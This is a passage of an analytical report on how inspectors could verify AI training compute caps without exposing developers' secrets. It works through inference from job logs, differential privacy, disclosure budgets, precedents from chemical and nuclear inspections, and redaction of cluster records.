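The observer could find the number of steps even without the traffic record, by dividing the 4.67 million seconds in the job log by 6.2. An error in N therefore has no effect on the number of steps, although it changes the other results:

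| Estimate of N | Tokens in 54 days | Tokens per batch | Steps | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 billion (20% too low) | 15.7 trillion | 20.9 million | 750,000 | 49 |
| 405 billion (correct) | 12.6 trillion | 16.7 million | 750,000 | 31 |
| 486 billion (20% too high) | 10.5 trillion | 13.9 million | 750,000 | 22 |

If an observer's estimate of N is 20 per cent too high, their estimates of D and B will be 17 per cent too low, and if it is 20 per cent too low, they will be 25 per cent too high. The error is largest in the ratio of tokens to parameters, because the observer divides by N twice to calculate it.

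The observer might be able to correct the error by assuming that the batch size is a power of two. The only power of two in the table's range is 16.8 million, and dividing N × B by it gives 404 billion parameters, which is almost exactly right. But the assumption would fail for DeepSeek-V4, whose largest batch had 94.4 million tokens.

The correction also depends on the chips' speed, which the observer may have had to guess. If the real speed was 10 per cent lower than the guess, N × D and N × B are both about 11 per cent too high. Downtime affects only the running time taken from the job log. If a tenth of that time was downtime, the estimates fall to 11.3 trillion tokens and about 680,000 steps, with the same batch size.

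### Measuring the loss in bits

One way to measure a disclosure is by how far it narrows the possibilities. If all the possible answers are equally likely,

bits gained = log₂(possibilities before ÷ possibilities after)

Halving the number of possibilities gives one bit, and reducing eight possibilities to one gives three.

Suppose an observer knows only that Llama's batch size was one of the eight powers of two from about 1 million to 134 million tokens. The step time alone does not rule any of them out, because each would fit some model size between 50 billion and 6.5 trillion parameters. The parameter count of 405 billion does not rule any out on its own either. Together, the two facts leave only one possible batch size, so the observer gains three bits of information.

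In practice each record would give a small hint, since developers tend to use larger batches for larger models. But adding up the losses from the separate records would still greatly underestimate the total.

Averages can also mislead. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* that one release can contain less information about a secret on average than another, yet give an attacker a better chance of guessing it. They prefer to measure the risk as the probability that the best-placed attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen margin. In the batch-size example, this probability rises from 12.5% to almost 100%.

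### Later visits, other inspectors and public sources

Two inspections together can reveal something that neither would reveal alone. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a count of employees who have a medical condition. The count alone reveals nothing about any one employee, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee has the condition.

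Totals for a data centre have the same weakness. If an operator had reported only the daily compute of the whole site, the reported total would have risen by about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP on the day the Llama run reached full size. At 400 TFLOP/s, one chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so an observer who recognised the cause of the jump could calculate that the new job used about 16,400 chips.

Two visits can also expose a change in method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists one configuration with 8,192 chips and another with 16,384, both with the same batch size. Their step times would have been about 11.5 and 6.2 seconds. An inspector who saw both could multiply step time by the number of chips and find that the work per step had hardly changed, so the batch had not doubled along with the cluster. If Meta used the same number of chips for each copy of the model on both visits, each copy must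 have been processing half as many sequences per step on the larger cluster. The inspector would not need to know N, because it is the same on both visits.

Old records can reveal more when new information is published. An inspector who had kept Llama's step time from an earlier visit could have calculated the batch size as soon as Meta announced the model's size. An operator therefore has to consider what it will publish later as well as what is already public.

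Several inspectors can also combine what they learn. If one state received the job log, another the power readings and a third the traffic records, each could stay within its own limits while the three together reproduced the whole calculation. Strict limits on each inspector would not prevent this unless they also restricted sharing between inspectors.

Public papers can fill gaps in the same way. The size of Llama's pipeline messages fits several layer widths, so an observer needs the sequence length to choose between them. Meta trained its smaller models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using similar recipes. If Meta had already published their sequence length of 8,192 tokens, an observer could have guessed that the larger model used the same length and calculated its layer width of 16,384.

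Even a job advertisement could help an observer. If a company advertised for engineers with experience of expert parallelism, the observer would suspect that it was training a mixture-of-experts model, and would then know to look for the model's full size in the gradient traffic.

### How random errors average out

An operator could try to protect a value by adding a random error to every reading. This works poorly if the inspector can take many readings. When the errors are independent and the true value stays the same,

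error of the average = error of one reading ÷ √n

where n is the number of readings. An error of 20 per cent falls to 4 per cent after 25 readings and to 2 per cent after 100. With a 4 per cent error in N, the observer in the worked example would estimate between 12.1 and 13.1 trillion tokens, compared with 10.5 to 15.7 trillion before.

Averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time. An observer who misunderstood how Meta sends its gradients could wrongly estimate from the traffic that a model has 608 billion parameters, and would get the same answer from every reading.

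*RAPPOR* (2014), which describes a system for collecting data from software users, warns that someone who receives repeated reports from the same user will almost certainly discover the truth unless the system takes special care. The system's main defence is to create one noisy answer and reuse it in place of the real one. This would suit a secret that stays the same throughout a run, such as the layer width, because the inspector would learn nothing new from a second reading.

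Values that change are harder to protect. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) explains that when the noisy answer changes, the observer learns that the true value has changed, though not what it was or is. If each small fluctuation triggers a new random error, the observer also receives many independent readings of nearly the same value. Llama's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because the midday heat slowed the chips. An operator that drew a new error every time the speed changed could give an inspector 25 readings to average in less than a month. The operator could instead treat all nearby speeds as one value, but the paper warns that the loss of accuracy may be extremely large.

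The operator would also have to give every inspector the same noisy answer. If five states each received their own version with a 20 per cent error, they could pool them and reduce the error to 9 per cent.

### Reconstructing a log from its totals

An inspector may be able to recover individual entries in a log even if the operator releases only totals. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) summarises the mathematical basis, a 2003 theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. The theorem concerns a database with n entries, each either 0 or 1. An attacker can ask how many entries in any chosen group are 1, but every answer contains an error. If the errors always stay below a limit proportional to √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the entries with about n × (log n)² questions.

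Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs, and the secret is whether each job belonged to a certain project. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so even errors of a few dozen jobs might not be enough to protect the entries. The attacker would need roughly a million answers. A human inspector would never ask that many questions, but software with access to the log could.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes how researchers used this kind of attack on Diffix, a real system that answered questions about private databases with noisy results. They also ran simulations with between 50 and 2,950 questions, which showed how the attack's accuracy depends on the size of the database, the size of the errors and the number of questions. The original attack required a complete list of the identifiers in the database, which an inspector with a numbered list of jobs would already have.

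The theorem applies more closely to a job log, which has thousands of entries, than to a model's design, which consists of a few numbers. An attacker also cannot always find a unique answer. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that many different databases may be consistent with the same published totals.

The operator can protect itself by adding larger errors to its answers or by allowing fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, explain that unless the number of questions is small compared with the number of entries, protecting the entries takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. An inspection needs answers accurate enough to check compliance, so limiting the questions is more practical.

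### Differential privacy and its limits

Differential privacy is a standard way to measure and limit this kind of loss. It requires that the result of an analysis be almost as likely with any one person's record as without it. In its simplest form,

probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same must hold the other way round. The number ε (epsilon) measures the loss of privacy, and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

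Under a composition rule, if an operator makes k releases with a loss of ε each, the total loss is at most k × ε. One release with ε = 0.1 can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11. After 25 such releases, the total loss is at most 2.5, and the factor is at most about 12.

*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) also gives an advanced rule that can make the total grow more slowly if the operator accepts a tiny chance of a larger loss. For 1,000 releases with ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 100, while the advanced rule gives about 27 with a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. For only 25 such releases, simple addition gives the lower limit.

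*Why Privacy Needs Composition* argues that composition has made differential privacy successful because combining information is the greatest threat to privacy. An operator could use this property to limit its total privacy loss without predicting how an inspector would combine the results. But the property holds only for releases that meet the definition of differential privacy, which readings from an ordinary power meter or a leaked parameter count would not.

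The larger problem is that differential privacy hides one record among many, but an operator's secret is usually a property of all the records together. Suppose an operator added a random error of about one second to each of the 750,000 step times in the Llama run. An inspector could no longer tell how long any particular step took. But averaging all the steps would nearly cancel the errors, so the inspector would know the average step time to within about a thousandth of a second.

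Lin and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a cloud company that shares performance records from its clusters but wants to hide the proportion of each server type it uses. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) also concludes that differential privacy cannot directly measure how much a release reveals about this kind of secret.

An operator could instead treat the entire training run as a single record to hide. The results would then have to look nearly the same whatever the operator had trained, so an inspector could not tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the secret first and distorting the data only as much as needed to hide it. They do this by grouping values into ranges.

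### A disclosure budget

The two sides could agree on a disclosure budget, which limits the total loss of confidentiality over all inspections, and deduct from it each time the operator releases a record. Statistical agencies face a similar problem. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) describes every published statistic as "a tiny cut" to the privacy of the people in the data, and recommends differential privacy to control the cumulative loss. Nobody has tried a disclosure budget in AI inspections.

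For a model's design, the limit would have to apply to what someone could infer from all the records together. For example, it could require that nobody be able to estimate the number of parameters to within a factor of two. Before each new release, the account keeper would recalculate what someone could infer from the new records, all the earlier ones, and everything that had since become public.

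Neither side is well placed to keep this account. The operator knows its secrets and can calculate the loss accurately, but it has an incentive to exaggerate the loss, as one would expect from Pozen's objection. An inspector has an incentive to understate it, and would need to know the secrets to check the figures. That leaves a small technical body that both sides trust, or software that both have examined. The account would need strong protection, because a list of which records combine to reveal which secrets would be very useful to a rival.

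The budget could also run out before the inspector knew whether the operator had complied. Suppose the operator wants to stop anyone from learning a finished run's total compute to within 5 per cent, and releases readings with a new random error of 20 per cent each time. The average of 16 readings would have an error of 5 per cent, so the budget allows 15. At one reading a month, it would last 15 months. Five states that took monthly readings and pooled them would use it up in three months.

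The inspector needs more readings when a run is closer to the cap. Training Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so far below a cap of 10²⁶ that one reading would be enough. For a run of 9 × 10²⁵, the inspector would need about 13 readings before the gap to the cap was twice the remaining error, a common standard for ruling out chance. A run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ would take 58, almost four times the budget. Repeating the same noisy answer at every inspection would protect the secret better, but the inspector's error would stay at 20 per cent, too large to confirm that either of the two larger runs was under the cap.

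An agreement needs to say in advance what happens when the budget runs out. If inspections stopped, an operator could encourage the inspector to spend the budget on minor questions and then start a forbidden run. If they continued as before, the budget would not limit anything. The agreement could reserve part of the budget for serious suspicions, or require operators that want to keep their exact compute secret to stay well below the cap. In this example, a run below about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be cleared within the budget.

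The inspector could also switch to yes-or-no questions, but each answer can still reveal up to one bit. An inspector who could change the threshold each time could narrow the range of possible values about 1,000-fold with ten questions. Asking only whether the run exceeded the agreed cap would avoid this.

The disclosure budget should not refill automatically each year, because an inspector still remembers what earlier records revealed. A new model might justify a new budget for its model size and batch size, since these can differ from the old model's. But developers often reuse their parallelism strategy and training methods, so earlier disclosures about those would still have to count against the budget.

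## How have other inspections protected industrial secrets?

Nobody has tried a disclosure budget, but for decades states have inspected one another's chemical and nuclear plants, which also contain secrets. The inspection agreements limit what an inspector may look at, carry away and publish. Some of these limits would also work in a data centre, but those designed for objects that can be covered up would not, because the secret in a job log is often a number that the inspector needs.

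### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to plants that states have declared. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state where it suspects a violation. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this can be any facility, declared or undeclared. Inspectors could therefore visit a drug company or a missile base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

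The inspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of its members. The inspected state can, however, negotiate how much the inspectors see, under the rules for managed access in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). These rules are as binding as the treaty's main articles, as the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out. The inspected state may:

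- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, stores and displays with shrouds
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products
- limit inspectors to a set number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose (random selective access)
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

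In return, the state must allow as much access as it can and may not use these measures to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, such as by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

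Under managed access, the state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, to stop anyone from driving evidence away. The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

The instrument's software enforces the limit on sample analysis. The inspectors' gas chromatograph separates a sample into its components, and a connected mass spectrometer breaks each component into charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses identifies the chemical, so an unrestricted instrument could reveal a company's ingredients and by-products. In the restricted mode, the software compares each pattern with a library of relevant chemicals, reports any matches and hides everything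 else.

This protects the company well, but the instrument cannot report a chemical not on the list. The treaty's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

The treaty also restricts how inspectors collect and handle information. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only what they need and may not record unrelated information they notice by chance. The plant can keep photographs, plans and documents locked up if inspectors need them only for that site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the inspected state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential information.

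A company whose secret leaked would have little recourse. The OPCW's director-general can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation itself is not liable.

Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested one since the treaty came into force. The OPCW still trains for them. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. The OPCW's thousands of routine inspections are better evidence that companies can accept the confidentiality rules. But states prepare for routine inspections by declaring the plants in advance, and they have less reason to fear them.

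### Enrichment plants

Inspecting a uranium enrichment plant is closer to verifying a compute cap, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon typically needs about 90. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of machines, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. An operator could rearrange the pipes to make highly enriched uranium, so inspectors need to see the cascades.

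The operator of an enrichment plant has good reason to keep inspectors away from the centrifuges. An inspector who learned their design could help spread nuclear weapons, which the inspections are meant to prevent. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

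In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, six countries that had or were developing centrifuges (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) worked on how to inspect centrifuge plants without exposing industrial secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom, also took part. They agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors ask to enter the cascade halls without warning four to 12 times a year, depending on the plant's size. The operator must let them in within two hours.

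Two hours is enough time to put away sensitive parts but not nearly enough to rebuild a cascade. Once inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route with an escort. They look for altered pipes and for unexpected equipment that feeds in or removes gas. They can also measure the gas's gamma rays through the pipe wall to determine how enriched the uranium is. The measurement contains no information about the spinning rotor, the most secret part of the centrifuge, which stays inside its casing.

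The separation isn't perfect. An inspector who knew the number of centrifuges and the plant's total output could calculate the output per centrifuge, which operators try to keep secret. Inspectors could use the same kind of calculation to infer facts about a model from chip counts and running times.

In the 1990s the IAEA added a more powerful method, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and laboratories analyse the uranium particles the cloth picks up. A single particle can show that someone made highly enriched uranium months or years earlier. Like a copied log, the cloth leaves the site, and a laboratory can test it again with better instruments. The cloth might also carry traces of the materials in the machines, so protecting the operator's secrets depends partly on what the laboratory agrees to look for.

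### Warheads

Secrets are hardest to protect in warhead inspections, because the radiation measurements that would help an inspector confirm that an object is a warhead would also reveal facts about its design. The radiation shows how much plutonium the warhead contains and of what kind.

An information barrier is a closed box that holds a radiation detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. In 2009, Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype to American colleagues. It checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms, and whether the proportions of its isotopes were typical of weapons.

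Both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner may worry that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector may worry that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But the inspector cannot open the box that measured the warhead, because it may still hold the secret. No arms-control treaty has put such a device into regular use.

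### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators. They take almost the opposite approach to protecting their secrets, showing a few people a great deal and then controlling what those people publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access like that of its own employees. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They assess the risks of the company's models rather than check a compute cap, but they may see some of the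 information that such a check would involve. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it kept a right to require narrow redactions. In the first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

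A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She refused to provide the full report or the missing information, which she said could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

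Anthropic had more power over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto publication and redact anything, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, the reviewers had seen only a risk report that Anthropic had written itself. Evaluators with deeper access have more secrets to leave out, so how much they have seen may matter more than the formal right to redact.

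Other arrangements fall in between. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact non-public information or withdraw, but METR did not need their approval to publish. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had agreed terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

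| Arrangement | Who may redact? | Can the inspected party block or delay publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | The inspected state proposes changes and the OPCW decides | No; the final report is due within 30 days |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Each company, for non-public information | A company could withdraw |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic, for any part | Anthropic had a veto |
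| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic, for non-public information | No veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |

The main difference is who makes the final decision on redactions. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected state can point out confidential information in the draft report that is unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides how to handle it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the inspected company makes the final decision. That may be tolerable for voluntary assessments, but under a compute cap it would let an operator delete the figures that showed a violation.

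The company also has to trust the evaluators with everything they see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) also reports that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate that held secrets from several leading companies would be a far more attractive target than METR.

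This model would be unsuitable for a rival state's inspectors even if its security were perfect. Restricting what they published would do little to protect industrial secrets if they could report everything to their own government.

### Which measures would work in a data centre?

A shroud works best when the inspector doesn't need to see what it covers. An operator could similarly remove job names and file paths from a job log, since an inspector can usually add up compute without them. But the inspector needs the number of chips and the running time, which a rival could also use to start estimating the model's size. Rounding these two figures would make both the compute total and the size estimate less precise.

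Logging off computers would be even less useful, because much of the evidence at a data centre is in the computers, whereas at a chemical plant most of it is in tanks and pipes. It would still make sense in the engineers' offices, where an inspector might otherwise glimpse a training logbook on a screen.

Inspecting servers at random is a good way to find large hidden jobs. Meta's cluster had 24,576 chips in 3,072 servers. If an operator secretly used a tenth of the servers for training, an inspector who chose 44 at random and could tell what each was doing would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.9⁴⁴) of missing the job. If each chip ran as fast as it did when training Llama, a job of that size would need more than three years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A job that reached the cap sooner would need more servers and be easier to find. The calculation would be less reassuring if the operator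 spread the job over many sites.

The inspector would have to pick chip-hours at random rather than log entries. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster, pretraining used nearly all the chip time, but a log entry picked at random would probably have been a small evaluation job.

Choosing servers to inspect at random would protect an AI operator less than choosing buildings at random protects a chemical plant. An inspector who enters three buildings at a plant learns little about the secrets in the others. But in a large training run, thousands of servers run each training step together, so readings from one server can reveal the step time of the whole job. The operator would have to limit what the inspector can measure on each server as well as how many servers the inspector can check.

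Instruments restricted to yes-or-no answers need a precise question. A compute cap provides one, and an automated check could answer it. Evaluators of broader risks rarely have such a question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Evaluators of such risks therefore have to look at a wide range of evidence, and a yes-or-no instrument would be of little use to them.

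An information barrier would also need trustworthy input. The radiation from plutonium is hard to fake, but an operator writes its own job log, and a barrier that read a false log would show a green light. A sensor on a power cable would be a better source, although the operator could still disguise the workload.

The timetable of a challenge inspection would be far too slow for job logs, which an operator could rewrite in minutes, and recording the vehicles at the gate would not help. The two-hour limit at enrichment plants is better suited to physical checks, such as comparing cables with a plan. For logs, the operator could regularly give the inspector a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, before any inspection. The code would not show what the file contained, but it would no longer match the file if anyone changed an entry.

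Escorts would be useful in any data centre. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention expects its escort officers both to protect a plant's confidential information and to clear up doubts that arise during an inspection. Data centre escorts could also stop a visitor from attaching a magnetic sensor to a power cable or leaving an antenna near a server. An escort who knew the cluster could explain an unusual reading on the spot, before it led to an accusation.

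The treaty also bars citizens of the requesting state and the inspected state from joining a challenge inspection team. A similar rule would keep a rival's own experts away from the logs. However, the requesting state may send an observer, and the inspectors must keep that person informed of their findings. At an AI facility, telling the observer only whether the operator had complied would be safer. Former inspectors would remain a risk, because many OPCW staff leave after at most seven years, and an AI inspector with that much experience would be valuable to a competitor.

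Keeping records on site may be the most important rule to adopt. A rival with a copy of Llama's traffic records could analyse them again whenever Meta published another fact or someone wrote better software. An inspector who read them in a locked room could take away only notes and memories. The inspector could still leave with a single number, such as the layer width, but few people could memorise thousands of transfer sizes and times.

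At one entry a second, an inspector would need about 139 hours to read 500,000 job records, the number that Balamurugan and Bush collected at Harvard, but a challenge inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours. The inspector would therefore need to bring software to read the records, which the operator would examine first. It would run on a computer that stays in the room, and the operator would check the results for unrelated secrets before the results left the room.

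An operator that withheld a record would still have to resolve the inspector's concern in another way. In an inspection of the Llama run, for example, Meta could have kept its chips' utilisation secret, because the run would have stayed below the cap even if the chips had run at peak speed. Meta would then have had to prove only that it had not used the faster 8-bit format. If an operator refused to offer any alternative, the inspector should report the refusal, just as inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

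## How far can redaction and coarsening limit what is learned?

Redaction removes fields or entries from a record, and coarsening reports values less precisely. Both work well for hiding facts the inspector does not need. An operator can hide its job names with almost no effect on a compute check, and a power meter that takes infrequent readings probably hides a model's layers. The amount of compute is harder to protect because the inspector needs that figure, and making it less precise for a rival makes it equally imprecise for the inspector.

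### Google's cluster records

In November 2011, Google published 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers so that outside researchers could study job scheduling. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains how the company disguised the data through what the paper calls systematic obfuscation. The records contained little personal information. Google was more concerned that competitors might learn about unreleased products, the total size of its computing fleet or the components it bought.

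It also wanted to avoid giving rivals a performance target. A year after Google announced that it had completed a standard sorting test in 68 seconds, Yahoo's engineers had roughly matched the time. A published utilisation figure could give AI developers a similar target.

| Field | What Google did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job and user names | Replaced each with a code | To hide which service was running, while letting researchers link repeated runs |
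| Software versions and similar attributes | Sorted the values and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on | To allow comparisons without showing the versions |
| Processor and memory capacity and use | Divided by the largest machine's capacity, then rounded | To hide the hardware configuration |
| Processor cycles and memory accesses per instruction | Left unchanged | They would probably have been useless in any other form |
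| Machines reserved for particular uses or users | Left out | The release was meant for research on scheduling |

Google made the codes with a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as the name. Without the key, an outsider who guesses a job's name cannot hash it and look for a match. Google also used a different key for each type of field, so nobody could match a code in one column with a code in another.

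The choice of cluster did more to protect Google's secrets than any of these changes. Releasing records from only one cluster hid the size of the fleet. Google picked an older cluster with no unusual hardware and a mixture of services, so that no especially sensitive service, such as advertising, dominated the data. An AI operator could not protect itself this way in an inspection, because it could run a forbidden job on a cluster it chose not to show.

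Rescaling gave much weaker protection, as Reiss and colleagues expected. Many programs use exactly one processor core at full speed, so a graph of processor use peaks clearly at one core, whatever the units. Anyone who finds this peak can convert every other value back to real units. The peak was still visible after the researchers grouped the values into steps of a fifth of a core.

Chip counts in an AI job log would be at least as easy to recover. If a log gave the size of the Llama 3 405B run as 1.0, anyone who knew that Meta used 16,384 chips could calculate the size of every other job. Scaling the counts unevenly would not help much if the log also contained totals, because each total has to equal the sum of its parts. With enough totals, an observer could work out how the operator had distorted the counts.

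Dates can also identify a job. Reiss and colleagues point out that if many tasks of one unnamed service crashed on the day of a publicised Gmail outage, the service was probably Gmail. A training run that ended shortly before a company released a model would be just as easy to recognise.

No one seems to have published a re-identification of a service in the Google data. This is only weak evidence that the data were safe, because a competitor that identified a service would have had good reason to keep quiet.

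Researchers and competitors could still use the disguised records to measure how much the workload had grown. Tirmazi (2020) compared them with a second set from 2019 and found that users submitted jobs 3.7 times as often as in 2011, on clusters of similar size, and that the scheduler had seven times as many tasks to place.

Google also released more detail over time. The original data gave average processor use over five-minute periods, and Google's *ClusterData2011 2* added a reading from one randomly chosen second in each period. According to Google Research's *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data*, the 2019 set shows how processor use was distributed within each period. If an AI operator released power readings in this form, an observer could see how far power fell between the busy and quiet parts of a training step, which a five-minute average would hide.

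### Limiting the number of bits

Google had to decide field by field what might be sensitive. *Safer Program Behavior Sharing through Trace Wringing* (Dangwal, Cui and colleagues, 2019) proposes a limit that does not depend on such judgements. If a company releases only *n* bits about a record, it cannot reveal more than *n* bits of information about that record.

They tested the idea on memory traces, which list every memory location that a program reads or writes. Chip designers use these traces to test new designs, but a trace can also expose a program's data. The method has four steps:

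1. Software draws the trace as an image, with time on one axis and memory location on the other.
2. It finds phases that repeat and keeps one example of each.
3. It reduces each example to a set of straight lines, because regular memory use appears as lines in the image.
4. The company compresses the lines and the order of the phases and releases only those. The recipient uses them to generate an artificial trace with similar patterns.

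The original traces contained 30 to 70 million memory accesses. Dangwal and colleagues judged the artificial traces by their miss rate, which is how often a program needs data that are not in the chip's small, fast memory. One program had a true miss rate of 12.3 per cent, and an artificial trace made from at most 10,000 bits gave 11.9 per cent. Another program had a true rate of 16.3 per cent. Its artificial trace gave 17.3 per cent with 100,000 bits but 74.5 per cent with 10,000, which would be useless to a designer.

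The method also stopped a known attack on encryption software. The researchers recovered part of every byte of a secret key from the original traces after 1,838 encryptions, but guessed every byte wrong with the artificial traces, even after 50,000. They still describe 10,000 bits as "a tremendous amount of information to leak".

Pal, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Camouflage*, later tested how well the artificial traces hide a program's input. Their software tried to identify which of 16 inputs had produced each trace. It was almost always right with original traces and right 17 per cent of the time with artificial ones, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing. However, the artificial traces were much less useful than the originals. For some programs, using them to rank competing chip designs gave an order that disagreed with the true ranking more often than it agreed. Pal and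 colleagues were promoting their own method, although they say they tuned the older one as well as they could.

Limiting a release to 10,000 bits would not protect the design of an AI model, because the main facts about a design take up very few bits. Suppose a rival considers 256 possible numbers of layers, 256 possible layer widths and eight possible batch sizes. Eight bits identify the number of layers, eight the width and three the batch size. The full description takes 19 bits, so a 10,000-bit release could hold it more than 500 times.

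The 10,000-bit limit would protect free text better than numbers. At eight bits per character, it would let through only 1,250 characters, a small part of a document like the 114-page OPT-175B logbook. To protect numbers such as the layer width, the limit would have to be close to the size of the inspector's answer, which is a single bit for a compute cap.

An inspector also could not use an artificial trace to check compliance, because that requires knowing what the operator's chips actually did. Such a trace can suit a chip designer, who only needs typical behaviour.

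### AI records field by field

An operator could coarsen each field of its records separately. The table uses figures from the Llama run where they exist.

| Field | Full value | Coarser value | What an inspector can still check | What a rival can still infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job name | Project, model type or file path | A code that stays the same for each project | Which attempts to add together | How many attempts a project took, and when |
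| Chip count | 16,384 | 10,000 to 20,000 | Compute to within a factor of two, if the other figures are exact | Rough size of the run |
| Start and end times | To the second | To the week | Length of a 67-day run to within about 10 per cent | Roughly when a new model might appear |
| Flow size | 18.8 gigabytes of gradient traffic per chip per step | More or less than 1 terabyte a day between two servers | Whether two servers are probably training together | Which servers share a job, but little about the model's size |
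| Endpoints | Individual chips | Buildings | Whether a run spans several buildings | How many buildings the run uses |
| Power | One reading a second | One average every 15 minutes | When large jobs ran and how much energy they used | Start, end and long interruptions |
| Memory use | Gigabytes in use on each chip | More or less than half full | Whether a chip is probably in use | Very little |

Job names are the easiest field to redact, as long as the operator replaces them with consistent codes. If the codes changed between inspections, an inspector could not add up the compute of a run that spanned two visits. But a rival with several sets of records could follow each project from its first small test to its final run if the codes stayed the same for years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each code until the run ended and then retire it.

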